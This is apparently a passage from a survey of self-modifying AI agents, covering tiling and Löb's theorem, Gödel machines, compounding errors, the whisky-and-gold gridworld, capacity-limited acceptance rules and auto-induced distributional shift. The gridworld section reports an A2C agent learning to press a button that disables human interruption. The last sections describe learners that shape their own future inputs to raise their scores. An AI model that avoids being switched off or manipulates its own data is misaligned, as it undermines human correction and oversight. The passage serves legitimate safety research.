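In the simplest method, the agent moves down a series of formal systems with each rewrite. The lowest system, *T*₀, is ZFC, and each higher one adds the assumption that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can therefore approve a successor that uses *T*₆. Each successor has a weaker system, however, and after seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and can't use the argument again. Designers could start with a higher system, but the agent would still reach *T*₀ after a finite number of rewrites.

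Fallenstein showed that a different, upward series also exists, an infinite sequence of systems in which each one trusts the next and all of them prove only true statements. This permits unlimited rewrites. However, the trust covers only claims that some computable check would expose at a finite time if they were false, such as "the AI never destroys the world". It doesn't cover the claim that someone will eventually press a button, because waiting for any finite time can't refute it.

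Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent could fit its utility into this form. The agent discounts future utility so that the total is finite. If an action is worse than the fallback, there will be some finite time when the utility the action has produced, plus the most it could still produce, is less than the utility the fallback would have produced by then. The method requires the utilities and discount factors to be computable.

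Parametric trust, also from the 2013 work on tiling agents, uses an unspecified whole number κ instead of naming a particular level in the series. A proof at level κ supports the corresponding conclusion at level κ − 1. Every generation can use the same written axioms, so the agent doesn't visibly run out of levels. But κ still stands for a finite number that falls by one at each step, so the guarantee covers only a limited horizon, and the designers must express the agent's goal to allow for that limit.

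Another approach replaces proof with probability. In probabilistic reflection, which Christiano and colleagues developed in 2013, a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. For example, if it gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that the probability lies in that range. It can't always know the exact value, which prevents the contradiction that arises when a system defines truth for its own statements. The original construction shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no practical way to compute them. Fallenstein and Soares note that the procrastination paradox also occurs in this approach, in almost the same form.

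Logical induction, introduced in 2016, is an algorithm for predicting which statements are true. It treats probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the algorithm comes to treat its own future estimates as reliable, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes, and it requires an enormous amount of computation. It also doesn't settle how an agent should choose its actions or successors. An index of online posts, *tiling agents*, lists a June 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

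*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys obstacles to good reasoning by agents that are part of their environment. One obstacle it lists is that such agents must reason about themselves.

### Recent work on agents that maximize expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility would not want to modify itself, and they present their results as mathematical sketches.

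Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. Such an agent would carry out a costly threat if being known to do so was a good policy from the start. In the earlier example with the thief, it could retaliate without first changing its goals, as long as the thief responded to how the agent would behave and not to how its code was written.

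In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the policy's outward behavior. As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that never modifies itself, so the agent never strictly prefers self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later calculation.

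In another version, the agent decides separately in each situation, while uncertain about its other decisions. This is closer to the problem of trusting a successor, but it can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again knowing that this is the second attempt. Two green choices pay $10, two red choices pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent believes its other choice is red with probability *q*, it expects 5*q* dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − *q*) dollars from pressing green. It therefore presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds, although pressing green both times would pay more.

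Demski and colleagues prove that this kind of agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself if no such coordination problem arises. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong, since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions, including one that each self-modification changes only the agent's response to a single observation.

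### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't approve a successor with the same proof system by reasoning that whatever the successor proves is true. To justify that reasoning, the machine would have to prove that the proof system is consistent, which it can't do.

The machine must show that a rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged, but it can't rule out that its current proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later prove anything and by luck adopt the best possible policy, in which case the rewrite would not be strictly better.

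Schmidhuber answers a closely related question by saying that a target theorem already covers later changes. He also says that probabilistic versions avoid some consistency problems, because an event with probability below 1 can fail to occur without contradicting the axioms. This deals with wrong predictions, but if the machine uses a formal system to prove statements about probabilities, Löb's theorem still limits how far that system can prove its own soundness.

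The two positions are partly compatible, because the optimality theorem describes what follows once the machine has a proof, while the obstacle concerns whether it can find one. Fallenstein and Soares show that one natural way of proving the target theorem fails, but other proofs might still work for particular rewrites.

Schmidhuber's example of a machine with a lever shows that some target theorems can be proved. Pressing the lever always gives the maximum reward, but the initial program starts with a long setup phase that earns nothing. Suppose the maximum is 1 per step and 1,000 steps remain. Rewriting the program to press the lever immediately earns 1,000, while an unchanged machine that uses even one more step for setup can earn at most 999. This holds whatever the unchanged machine might prove later, so justifying the rewrite doesn't require trust in the machine's proof system.

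His example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is harder to justify, although he suggests that the machine could easily prove the change worthwhile. The faster searcher would find the same proofs sooner, but that helps only if acting on those proofs is beneficial, and the machine can't assume this in general. It would have to prove it from more specific facts about the task. The obstacle therefore affects the open-ended improvements to the proof searcher that make the design most interesting, though it doesn't prevent every rewrite.

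### From design to implementation

Schmidhuber ends the 2006 version of his paper by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as axioms to make a practical machine. His group published work toward an implementation in 2012, but no one seems to have published a run in which a complete Gödel machine found and carried out a useful rewrite on a realistic task. Some recent coding agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use the idea of self-rewriting but test changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help.

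### What self-revision cannot compute

Even an agent that could find every available proof could solve only some problems. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers an agent with access to some source of answers, *A*, which might be a database or nothing. Let C(*A*) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to *A* can solve for every input, with no limit on time or memory.

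Lu proves that if a computable procedure with access to *A* carries out all the agent's revisions, and the agent always stops with the right answer, the problem it solves was already in C(*A*). The proof treats the solver, memory, evaluator, interpreter and improvement method as one state. A single ordinary program can simulate every step, including changes to the improvement method, and give the agent's final answer. The number of revisions can vary between inputs and needs no upper limit.

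One problem outside C(*A*) is the halting problem for programs that can consult *A*, which asks whether such a program will eventually stop when given its own code as input. Suppose a program *H* that can also consult *A* always answered correctly. We could then use *H* to write another such program that runs forever when *H* predicts it will stop and stops when *H* predicts it will run forever, so *H* would be wrong about it. An agent with access only to *A* therefore can't solve this problem for every program, however much it revises itself.

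The limit also affects how an agent judges changes to itself. Suppose an agent with an unlimited lifetime considers a rewrite that would run some program in the background. The agent would behave as it does now unless the program stopped, and would then switch to a better strategy. The rewrite is an improvement exactly when the program stops, so no procedure can judge all such rewrites correctly. Schmidhuber's machine would ignore the cases it couldn't settle. He also notes that a machine with a limited lifetime encounters only a limited number of events, so results about infinitely many cases may matter little in practice.

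An agent can do more if it may change its answer at any time. It could begin by assuming that a program never stops, run the program, and change its answer if the program does stop. For each program, the answer changes at most once and is eventually correct. But while the program is running, the agent may be unable to tell whether its answer is final. Lu shows that no general procedure can determine when such an agent's answers have stopped changing.

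An agent can still improve in practice within C(*A*). It could store more and more answers to a solvable problem and respond faster each time, or find a much more efficient method. Information from people, experiments or other programs can expand the set of problems the agent can solve if it includes answers the agent couldn't compute itself. A fixed, finite collection of training data can't expand the set, because someone could write the same data into an ordinary program from the start.

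Lu also studies when an agent can prove that it has learned enough from a teacher to continue alone. In one example, every candidate rule checks whether an odd number of 1s appears in a chosen subset of a number's last three binary digits. After asking about 3, 5 and 6, the agent can't distinguish the rule "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" from "the third digit from the right is 1". Both rules give no, yes and yes for those numbers, but they give different answers for 1. Asking about 3, 5 and 1 instead would identify the rule, and the agent could then prove its answer correct for every number.

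This proof works because the agent knows the full family of possible rules and which questions distinguish them. Lu proves that no general procedure with access only to *A* can obtain this information from arbitrary programs. The accompanying formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, covers only parts of the theory so far.

In simulations with 12 binary features, an agent that revised its method of choosing questions adapted well after the distribution of inputs changed. Its answers were provably correct for an average of 49.7 percent of inputs over the learning period, weighted by how often the inputs occurred, compared with 9.4 percent for an agent with a fixed method. But a simple rule that chose the most informative question from the current sample reached 53.2 percent in about a ninth of the computing time.

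## What happens when a self-modifying agent makes mistakes?

The Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes itself, but most agents would have to rely on judgments that are sometimes wrong. The theorem that a realistic agent's successors all serve its original goals does not cover such agents, because it assumes the agent always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, extends the same model to nearly perfect agents. Small errors in choosing actions can grow exponentially as the agent modifies itself, while small errors in its values, its model of the environment or its discount factor do not grow but can significantly reduce its performance from the start.

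### Four imperfections

An agent's expected total utility is still at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The loss at step *t* is how far the agent's expected utility from that step onward falls short, with the utility at step *t* counted in full. Tětek and colleagues proved an upper limit on this loss for each imperfection.

An agent that chooses suboptimally starts with an action, including its choice of successor, that is worth at most ε less than the best one. After *t* steps, its average loss is at most

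$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

An agent with slightly wrong values scores each step with a utility function that is off by at most ε. Its loss is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent with a wrong model of the environment misjudges the probability of any event at the next step by at most ε. Its loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

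The last agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ\*, so it is too impatient. If γ is close to 1, its loss is at most about

$$\frac{2(\gamma^{*})^{k}-1}{1-\gamma^{*}},\qquad k=-\frac{1}{\log_2\gamma}$$

Here *k* is the number of steps after which the agent counts a reward at half its value. (The paper's short version of this formula omits the minus sign in *k*, which would put the loss above the maximum possible.)

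With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the first three limits are:

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 21 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | 0.01 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Wrong values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong model | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

For each row, one can construct an agent that loses at least half of what the limit allows.

An agent that is too impatient can lose most of the reward available to it. Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99, so the maximum discounted total is 100, but the agent uses 0.9. One plan gives a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing. Another gives nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. The agent values the first plan at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the correct discount factor, the plans are worth 6.8 and 93.2, so the agent loses 86.4, close to the maximum possible loss of 87.2.

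### How errors in choosing compound

Tětek and colleagues prove that exponential growth is possible by constructing an agent that slowly drifts into doing nothing useful. Suppose working earns 1 per step and idling earns 0, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01 as before. The agent's first policy works and names a successor, which works and names another, and so on. From step 67 onward, all the policies idle.

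At step 1, the idle steps are so far away that they cost only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or 0.0096. The initial choice is therefore within the permitted error of 0.01. But the cost of the same plan rises as the idle steps come closer:

| Step | Share of the agent's remaining utility that it will lose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 1% |
| 45 | 10% |
| 60 | 48% |
| 67 | 100% |

The loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, or about 11 percent when the discount factor γ is 0.9. It grows faster when the agent discounts future rewards more heavily.

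A later version of the agent could stop the decline by choosing a better successor, but only the initial policy has to be within 0.01 of the best. From step 2 on, the policy in force no longer meets that standard. The initial agent selected it when its faults seemed almost harmless, and nothing ensures that it chooses successors as carefully as the initial agent did.

The contrast with an agent that cannot modify itself depends on Tětek and colleagues' assumption that such an agent is within ε of optimal in every situation it reaches. If it had to meet that standard only at the start, it could follow a fixed policy of working for 66 steps and then idling, with exactly the same result as the self-modifying agent. Self-modification is dangerous because the agent can replace whatever mechanism kept its later choices accurate. If every successor also had to be within ε of optimal when it took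 over, the loss would never exceed ε.

The limit also applies only on average. A successor might work normally until it receives one particular observation, then fail forever. The observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and if it comes at the first step, the agent loses the remaining 9 units of utility. The expected loss is only 0.009, so an agent with a permitted error of 0.01 could accept this successor.

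Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers value later utility as little as the agent does, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standards. The problem is serious if they care about the long run but chose the discount factor to make planning easier.

### Why wrong information does not compound

An agent with wrong information but perfect judgment chooses the best successor according to its own values, model and discount factor. Everitt and colleagues proved that every successor then acts as well by those standards as the original would have. The agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, but self-modification does not make the mistake worse.

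The factor of 2 in the limit on losses from wrong values comes from comparing two plans. If the agent's estimate of any plan's value is off by at most *d*, the agent can overrate the plan it chooses by up to *d* and underrate the best plan by up to *d*, so it loses at most 2*d*. Errors of at most ε per step add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) after discounting, so the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ).

Errors in the model build up within a single prediction. If each step has a 1 percent chance of departing from the forecast, the forecast has a 63 percent chance of going wrong within 100 steps. A patient agent relies more on distant predictions, so these errors harm it more. With ε at 0.01, the limit on the loss from a wrong model is 17 percent of the maximum utility when γ is 0.9 but 99.5 percent when γ is 0.99. But raising γ slows the growth of choice errors. If the initial error is 0.1 percent of the maximum,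 the loss becomes total after 67 steps when γ is 0.9 and after about 690 when γ is 0.99. Designers therefore cannot reduce both risks just by making the agent more patient.

When the error in the utility function is random at each step, the agent can still lose, on average, a quarter of what it could lose if the error were chosen to do the most harm. Tětek and colleagues offer no comparable result for random errors in choosing, so it is unclear how often such errors would compound in practice. They also assume that the agent has unlimited power to modify itself and that no human can correct it. They suggest that giving an agent explicit knowledge of its own fallibility might make it more reluctant to change itself.

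### An agent that does not know what a change will do

All four of these agents know which of their actions modify them, but a learning agent may have to find out by trying. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested such agents in a simple environment called whisky and gold, one of a set designed to expose safety problems.

The agent moves one cell at a time through a small walled grid. It loses 1 point per step and receives 50 points for reaching a gold coin. The episode ends when the agent reaches the coin or after 100 steps. The agent can also drink a flask of whisky, which earns 5 points but raises its exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.9, so that it acts at random most of the time. It can observe whether it has drunk the whisky. The intended solution is to walk around the flask.

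Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a neural-network agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. One used the Q-learning update and the other the SARSA update. They trained each version for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation. The SARSA version learned to avoid the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it and earned less reward. They left out A2C, a third agent they used in their other environments, because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

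The results differ because Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will take the best available action next, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the gold is six steps away through the flask and eight steps away around it. Walking around earns 50 − 8 = 42 points, ignoring discounting and the sober agent's exploration. Drinking and then going straight to the gold would earn 5 + 50 − 6 = 49, so Q-learning gives drinking the higher value.

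After drinking, however, the agent moves in a random direction 90 percent of the time. It moves toward the gold with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and away from it with a probability of 0.225. On average it advances a tenth of a cell per step, so in open space six cells would take about 60 steps. The return would be about 5 + 50 − 60 = −5. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so it learns that drinking is a bad choice.

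More data would not correct the Q-learning agent. Its estimate is accurate for an agent that could follow the best policy after drinking, but the agent never accounts for its own inability to do so. The ignorant agent similarly leaves the effect of a modification out of its plans. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns about a policy other than the one it follows, while SARSA is on-policy. When Leike and colleagues made the Q-learning version partly on-policy by using three actual steps of reward in each update instead of one, it quickly learned to avoid the flask.

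The same indifference can be useful. In another of their environments, a cell on the way to the goal has a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, as a human operator might. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press it. Rainbow with Q-learning did not, as earlier theory had predicted, although the researchers had to make it learn from the action actually carried out during an interruption. An agent that accounts for everything that alters its behavior can avoid harmful changes to itself but may also avoid being switched off.

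SARSA's success also depended on repeated trials. The whisky wore off at the end of each episode, so the agent could drink many times and learn from the results. Without these resets, an agent might never recover from a permanent change well enough to learn that it was a mistake.

### The conflict between present utility and later learning

A change can also do harm that no single trial reveals, by making it impossible to learn reliably from the available data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, an earlier version of their paper on statistical limits, divide a learner into five parts that it might change:

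- the algorithm, which includes the update rule, the learning rates and the decision when to stop
- the representation, meaning the set of models the learner can choose from
- the architecture, or how its components connect
- the substrate, or the machine and memory it runs on
- the metacognitive rule, which decides which changes to consider and accept

They use a standard definition of learnability from statistics, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A set of models is learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, there is a finite number of examples from which the learner can, with high probability, find a model almost as accurate as the best in the set. That number must be enough whatever process generates the data.

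For tasks with yes-or-no answers, this depends on the set's capacity, or VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the set contains a model for every possible combination of answers. Consider models that answer "yes" for all numbers above some cutoff. A single number can get either answer, but with two numbers, none of these models gives "yes" for the smaller and "no" for the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Models that answer "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree *d* is positive have a VC dimension of *d* + 1, since each additional degree allows one more switch between "yes" and "no".

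If the capacity is at most *K*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error a model shows on *m* examples differs from its true error by at most about

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

for every model in the set at once, where *c* is a constant. Doubling the capacity therefore requires roughly twice as many examples for the same accuracy. If capacity has no upper limit, no number of examples is enough for all the models the learner might adopt.

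The paper's central theorem concerns the set of all models the agent could ever adopt under its own rule for accepting changes. This set is learnable, whatever process generates the data, if and only if its capacity is bounded. Changes to the architecture matter because they change this set. Changes to the algorithm leave the set the same, so they cannot make up for unlimited capacity.

The first version of the paper stated the condition incorrectly. It required a common limit on the capacity of each set of models the agent might adopt, but the limit has to apply to all the sets combined. The later version explains that limiting each set does not limit their combined capacity. For example, a set with a single model has a VC dimension of 0, but 1,024 such sets can together contain a model for every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, which gives a VC dimension of 10.

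An agent can cross the boundary through changes that all look like improvements. Wang and colleagues assume that some change is always available that raises capacity by at least 1 without worsening the fit to the current data, and that the agent's utility function gives a small bonus for capacity. Each such change then provably raises utility immediately, so the agent accepts it, and capacity grows without limit.

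Suppose an agent fits a polynomial to ten examples whose answers came from coin flips, and it keeps raising the polynomial's degree. At degree 9 it can match all ten answers, although no model can predict the next flip better than chance. The agent would have reached the same perfect score with any other answers, so the score is not evidence that it has learned to predict flips.

The bonus for capacity is a strong assumption that makes the growth certain. Without it, the theorem still shows that an unrestricted agent could lose its guarantee, but not that it will. The agent also considers only the immediate effect of a change, unlike a Gödel machine. And its capacity is still finite after any finite number of changes, so what matters in practice is whether that capacity has grown too large for its data.

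Reducing an agent's capacity can also make tasks unlearnable. The cutoff models above are easy to learn on an ordinary computer, but an agent that moves to a machine with only eight possible memory states can store at most eight different cutoffs. It will therefore fail on some tasks no matter how many examples it sees.

### Choosing a change on too little data

Even when every available model is simple, testing too many changes on too few tasks can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and considers 20 changes to itself. Each would lower its success rate to 60 percent, but the agent doesn't know this. It tests each change on ten new tasks and accepts any change with which it succeeds on at least nine.

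The probability that a particular change passes is

$$10\times0.6^9\times0.4+0.6^{10}\approx0.046$$

If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 harmful changes passes is 1 − 0.954²⁰, or about 61 percent. With 100 harmful changes, it rises to 99 percent. An agent that gets better at inventing changes but not at testing them may therefore adopt more bad ones. Testing each change on 100 tasks and requiring 90 successes reduces the probability that any of the 20 passes to less than one in 100 million.

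Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule called Two-Gate to prevent such mistakes. A change has to pass two tests:

1. On separate validation data, its error must be lower than the current error by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the largest gap expected between measured and true error, and τ is a safety margin.
2. The new set of models must lie within a fixed collection whose capacity suits the amount of training data.

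The first test counts ε_V twice because the data might make the new model look better than it is and the current one look worse. If the measured errors are within ε_V of the true ones, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. For example, if the error starts at 30 percent, can fall no lower than 10 percent and drops by at least 2 points each time, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

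In the example, the agent compares 21 versions of itself, including the current one. For a finite list of *N* versions tested on *n* tasks, a standard bound gives

$$\varepsilon_V=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95 percent confidence, with τ at 0, the first gate requires these measured gains:

| Validation tasks | Required gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 116 points |
| 100 | 37 points |
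| 1,000 | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points |

With ten test tasks, the gate rejects every change. With 100, it would usually reject even a change that made the agent succeed every time, because an agent that already succeeds 70 percent of the time can improve by only 30 percentage points. The rule helps keep the agent from adopting changes that scored well by chance, but it also rejects many small, useful changes unless the agent can easily run many more tests.

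The agent can use the same validation data for many decisions if it fixed the set of models and the thresholds before seeing the data. If it uses the validation results to design its next changes, it needs fresh data or a method that corrects for the reuse. It must also be unable to weaken the gates.

### How strong is the evidence?

The first version of the paper compared Two-Gate with a policy that kept enlarging its set of models. Two-Gate accepted a few early changes and then stopped, ending with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for the other policy. In another experiment, the set of models stayed fixed and the only choice was whether to keep updating. The gap between test and training loss stayed smaller when the learner stopped once its learning rates added up to a preset total than when it continued. The current version leaves out the experiments and relies on the proofs.

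The main objection is that large neural networks often perform well even when their capacity is far too high for these guarantees. Wang and colleagues accept this, and in their later version they describe the capacity limit as a condition for worst-case guarantees, not as a claim that large models fail. In their first version, they warned more confidently that accumulated growth in capacity creates a risk that no helpful bias in training can remove, but the experiment does not establish so general a claim.

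A more basic limitation is that the theorems assume independent examples from a process that never changes. An agent whose actions determine its data violates this assumption, so Two-Gate offers no protection against the hot stove effect. There may also be no reliable way to calculate the joint capacity of a real system's model, tools and other components.

A capacity limit also does not ensure that an agent can still be corrected. An agent that reduced its options to a single model would satisfy any limit, and it would count as learnable because it always finds the best model in its set, but no feedback could change its answers. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) proposes a minimum standard of "teachability". Before accepting a change, the agent would test the modified version by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring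 how much it improves on related cases it has not seen. The agent would have to reject changes that reduced this improvement too much. The paper also suggests reserving some adjustable parts of the network for corrections, so that ordinary training cannot use them up.

In an example with a small classifier, one copy stopped training at a preset limit, and the other continued until its learning rates added up to 2.4 times as much. Both copies then received the same corrections.

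| Measure | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% ± 0.4 | 91.5% ± 0.5 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain in accuracy from corrections, in points | 0.50 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that the learner became less responsive to correction while its accuracy hardly changed. But the differences in the last two rows are smaller than the reported spreads, and the corrections helped by only about half a percentage point in either case. The experimenters set the length of training and kept the form of the model fixed, so the result is about longer training, not about an agent that chose to change how it learns.

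## Does a second layer of learning lead agents to shape their own future inputs?

Wang and colleagues' guarantees do not cover a learner whose output changes the data it receives next. A news site that shows inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderate ones. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the site's recommendation program becomes more accurate without learning anything more about them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) name this effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes.

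A learner's influence on its own future inputs can be useful. For example, a good collision-warning system makes drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. This influence becomes a problem when it lets the learner raise its score in a way its designers did not intend. One precaution is to train the learner only on its immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing its future inputs. Krueger and colleagues found that adding a second layer of learning, or outer loop, can defeat this precaution, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

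### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In the news example, an incentive to drive readers away exists if some readers are easier to predict than others. A program trained only to predict the next click gets no signal about who will visit tomorrow, so the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compared several such programs after a week of use could reveal it. Even then, the programs might not act on it, because it could be too hard to learn which articles drive people away. Good behavior therefore doesn't show that an incentive is hidden.

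Hiding a program's incentive to change its readers' opinions does not forbid the program from changing them, so it may still do so by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the program for keeping opinions fixed, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

An earlier version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, described online training with an outer loop as creating a hidden incentive. The later version states more exactly that the environment supplies the incentive and the outer loop reveals it.

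### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it to adjust meta-parameters while networks train. A common version works as follows:

1. Start a population of learners with different weights and meta-parameters.
2. Train each learner with its ordinary update rule for a set interval.
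3. Measure each learner's performance.
4. Replace the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, including their weights and meta-parameters.
5. Multiply each of the copies' meta-parameters by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and return to step 2.

On a set of three-dimensional games, this method raised one agent's average final performance to 106 percent of the human level, compared with 93 percent for a random search with the same number of learners. Copying good weights alone helped, but copying both weights and meta-parameters worked best.

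A toy problem from the same paper shows why copying helps so much. Two learners each try to find the best values for two numbers, but each can improve only one of them. Working separately, they get stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its direction of search, they reach the maximum of 1.2.

An outer loop that set only the learning rate could at most influence an agent's behavior indirectly. Population-based training selects among the policies themselves, many times in a single run.

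### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments, which they call unit tests. Each contains an incentive, and a learner that pursues it fails the test.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, both with a mean of zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0. The learner's loss is its squared error.

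The best prediction for the present step is zero for both numbers. If σ² is 1, this gives an expected total error of 1 + 1 = 2 at every step. If the learner instead always predicts 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second, its expected error on the second number rises to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but its error on the first number is 0 from the next step on. The wrong prediction therefore adds 0.25 to the expected total error at the first step and reduces it by 0.75 at each later step.

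Ordinary gradient descent cannot find this strategy because it reduces only the present error. If the prediction for the second number is *p*, its expected squared error is 1 + *p*², so each update moves *p* toward zero on average.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous action:

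| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now, whatever it did before, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

With a discount factor γ, cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and brings a later benefit worth γ, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, meaning the agent should value only its present reward. An agent that does this defects and passes the test.

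The policy is a single number that determines the probability of defecting. The inner loop adjusts it with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward it brings. In the runs with an outer loop, population-based training compared agents by their reward at the last step of each interval.

Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training and a large population, they often failed. They failed the game by cooperating, and the prediction test by making the wrong prediction that reduced their later error.

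Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to copy that agent while the inner loop is pushing it toward defection.

### Why selection favors cooperation

Agents may cooperate because the outer loop evaluates them over a longer period than the inner loop does. But they also cooperated when the interval between selections was a single step, so that each selection used only one immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to the correlation between consecutive actions, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too.

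A short calculation shows how this works. If an agent cooperates with a constant probability *p*, its average reward is

$$p-\frac{p}{2}-\frac12=\frac{p-1}{2}$$

The first term depends on the agent's previous action and the second on its present one. An agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time gets an average reward of −0.05, and one that cooperates 10 percent of the time gets −0.45. Selection on a single reward therefore tends to favor the more cooperative agent, although either agent would get 0.5 more at that step by defecting.

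Krueger and colleagues illustrate selection at every step with five agents that all cooperate until agent 1 starts to defect. The example leaves out the inner loop. At each step, the worst agent becomes a copy of the best:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Each of the others | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | 0 | Agent 1 stays a defector |
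| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | 0 | Agent 1 stays a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

The paper describes the first two steps and concludes that the cycle repeats. But if we keep applying the same rule, defection dies out because each new defector gains only once. Either way, most of the population keeps cooperating.

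Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to test the explanations separately. To test the effect of a longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which maximized the sum of the rewards over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon can lead to cooperation without any copying between agents.

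One experiment tested the effect of correlation by removing the outer loop and training the agent with Q-learning, with the discount factor γ set to 0 and random choices on 10 percent of steps. In three of the five runs shown in the main paper, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

The agent cannot observe its previous action, so it keeps just one estimate for each action, the average reward it has received for that action. If the previous action were cooperation half the time, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats the action it currently prefers. While it prefers to cooperate, it defects on only about one step in 20, usually for a reward of 0.5, so its estimate for defecting rises slowly. Once that estimate is higher, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −0.5 each time after the first, and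 soon returns to cooperating. Like the ε-greedy learner with a risky option, it spends most of its time in the phase when its estimates change slowly, which here is when it prefers to cooperate.

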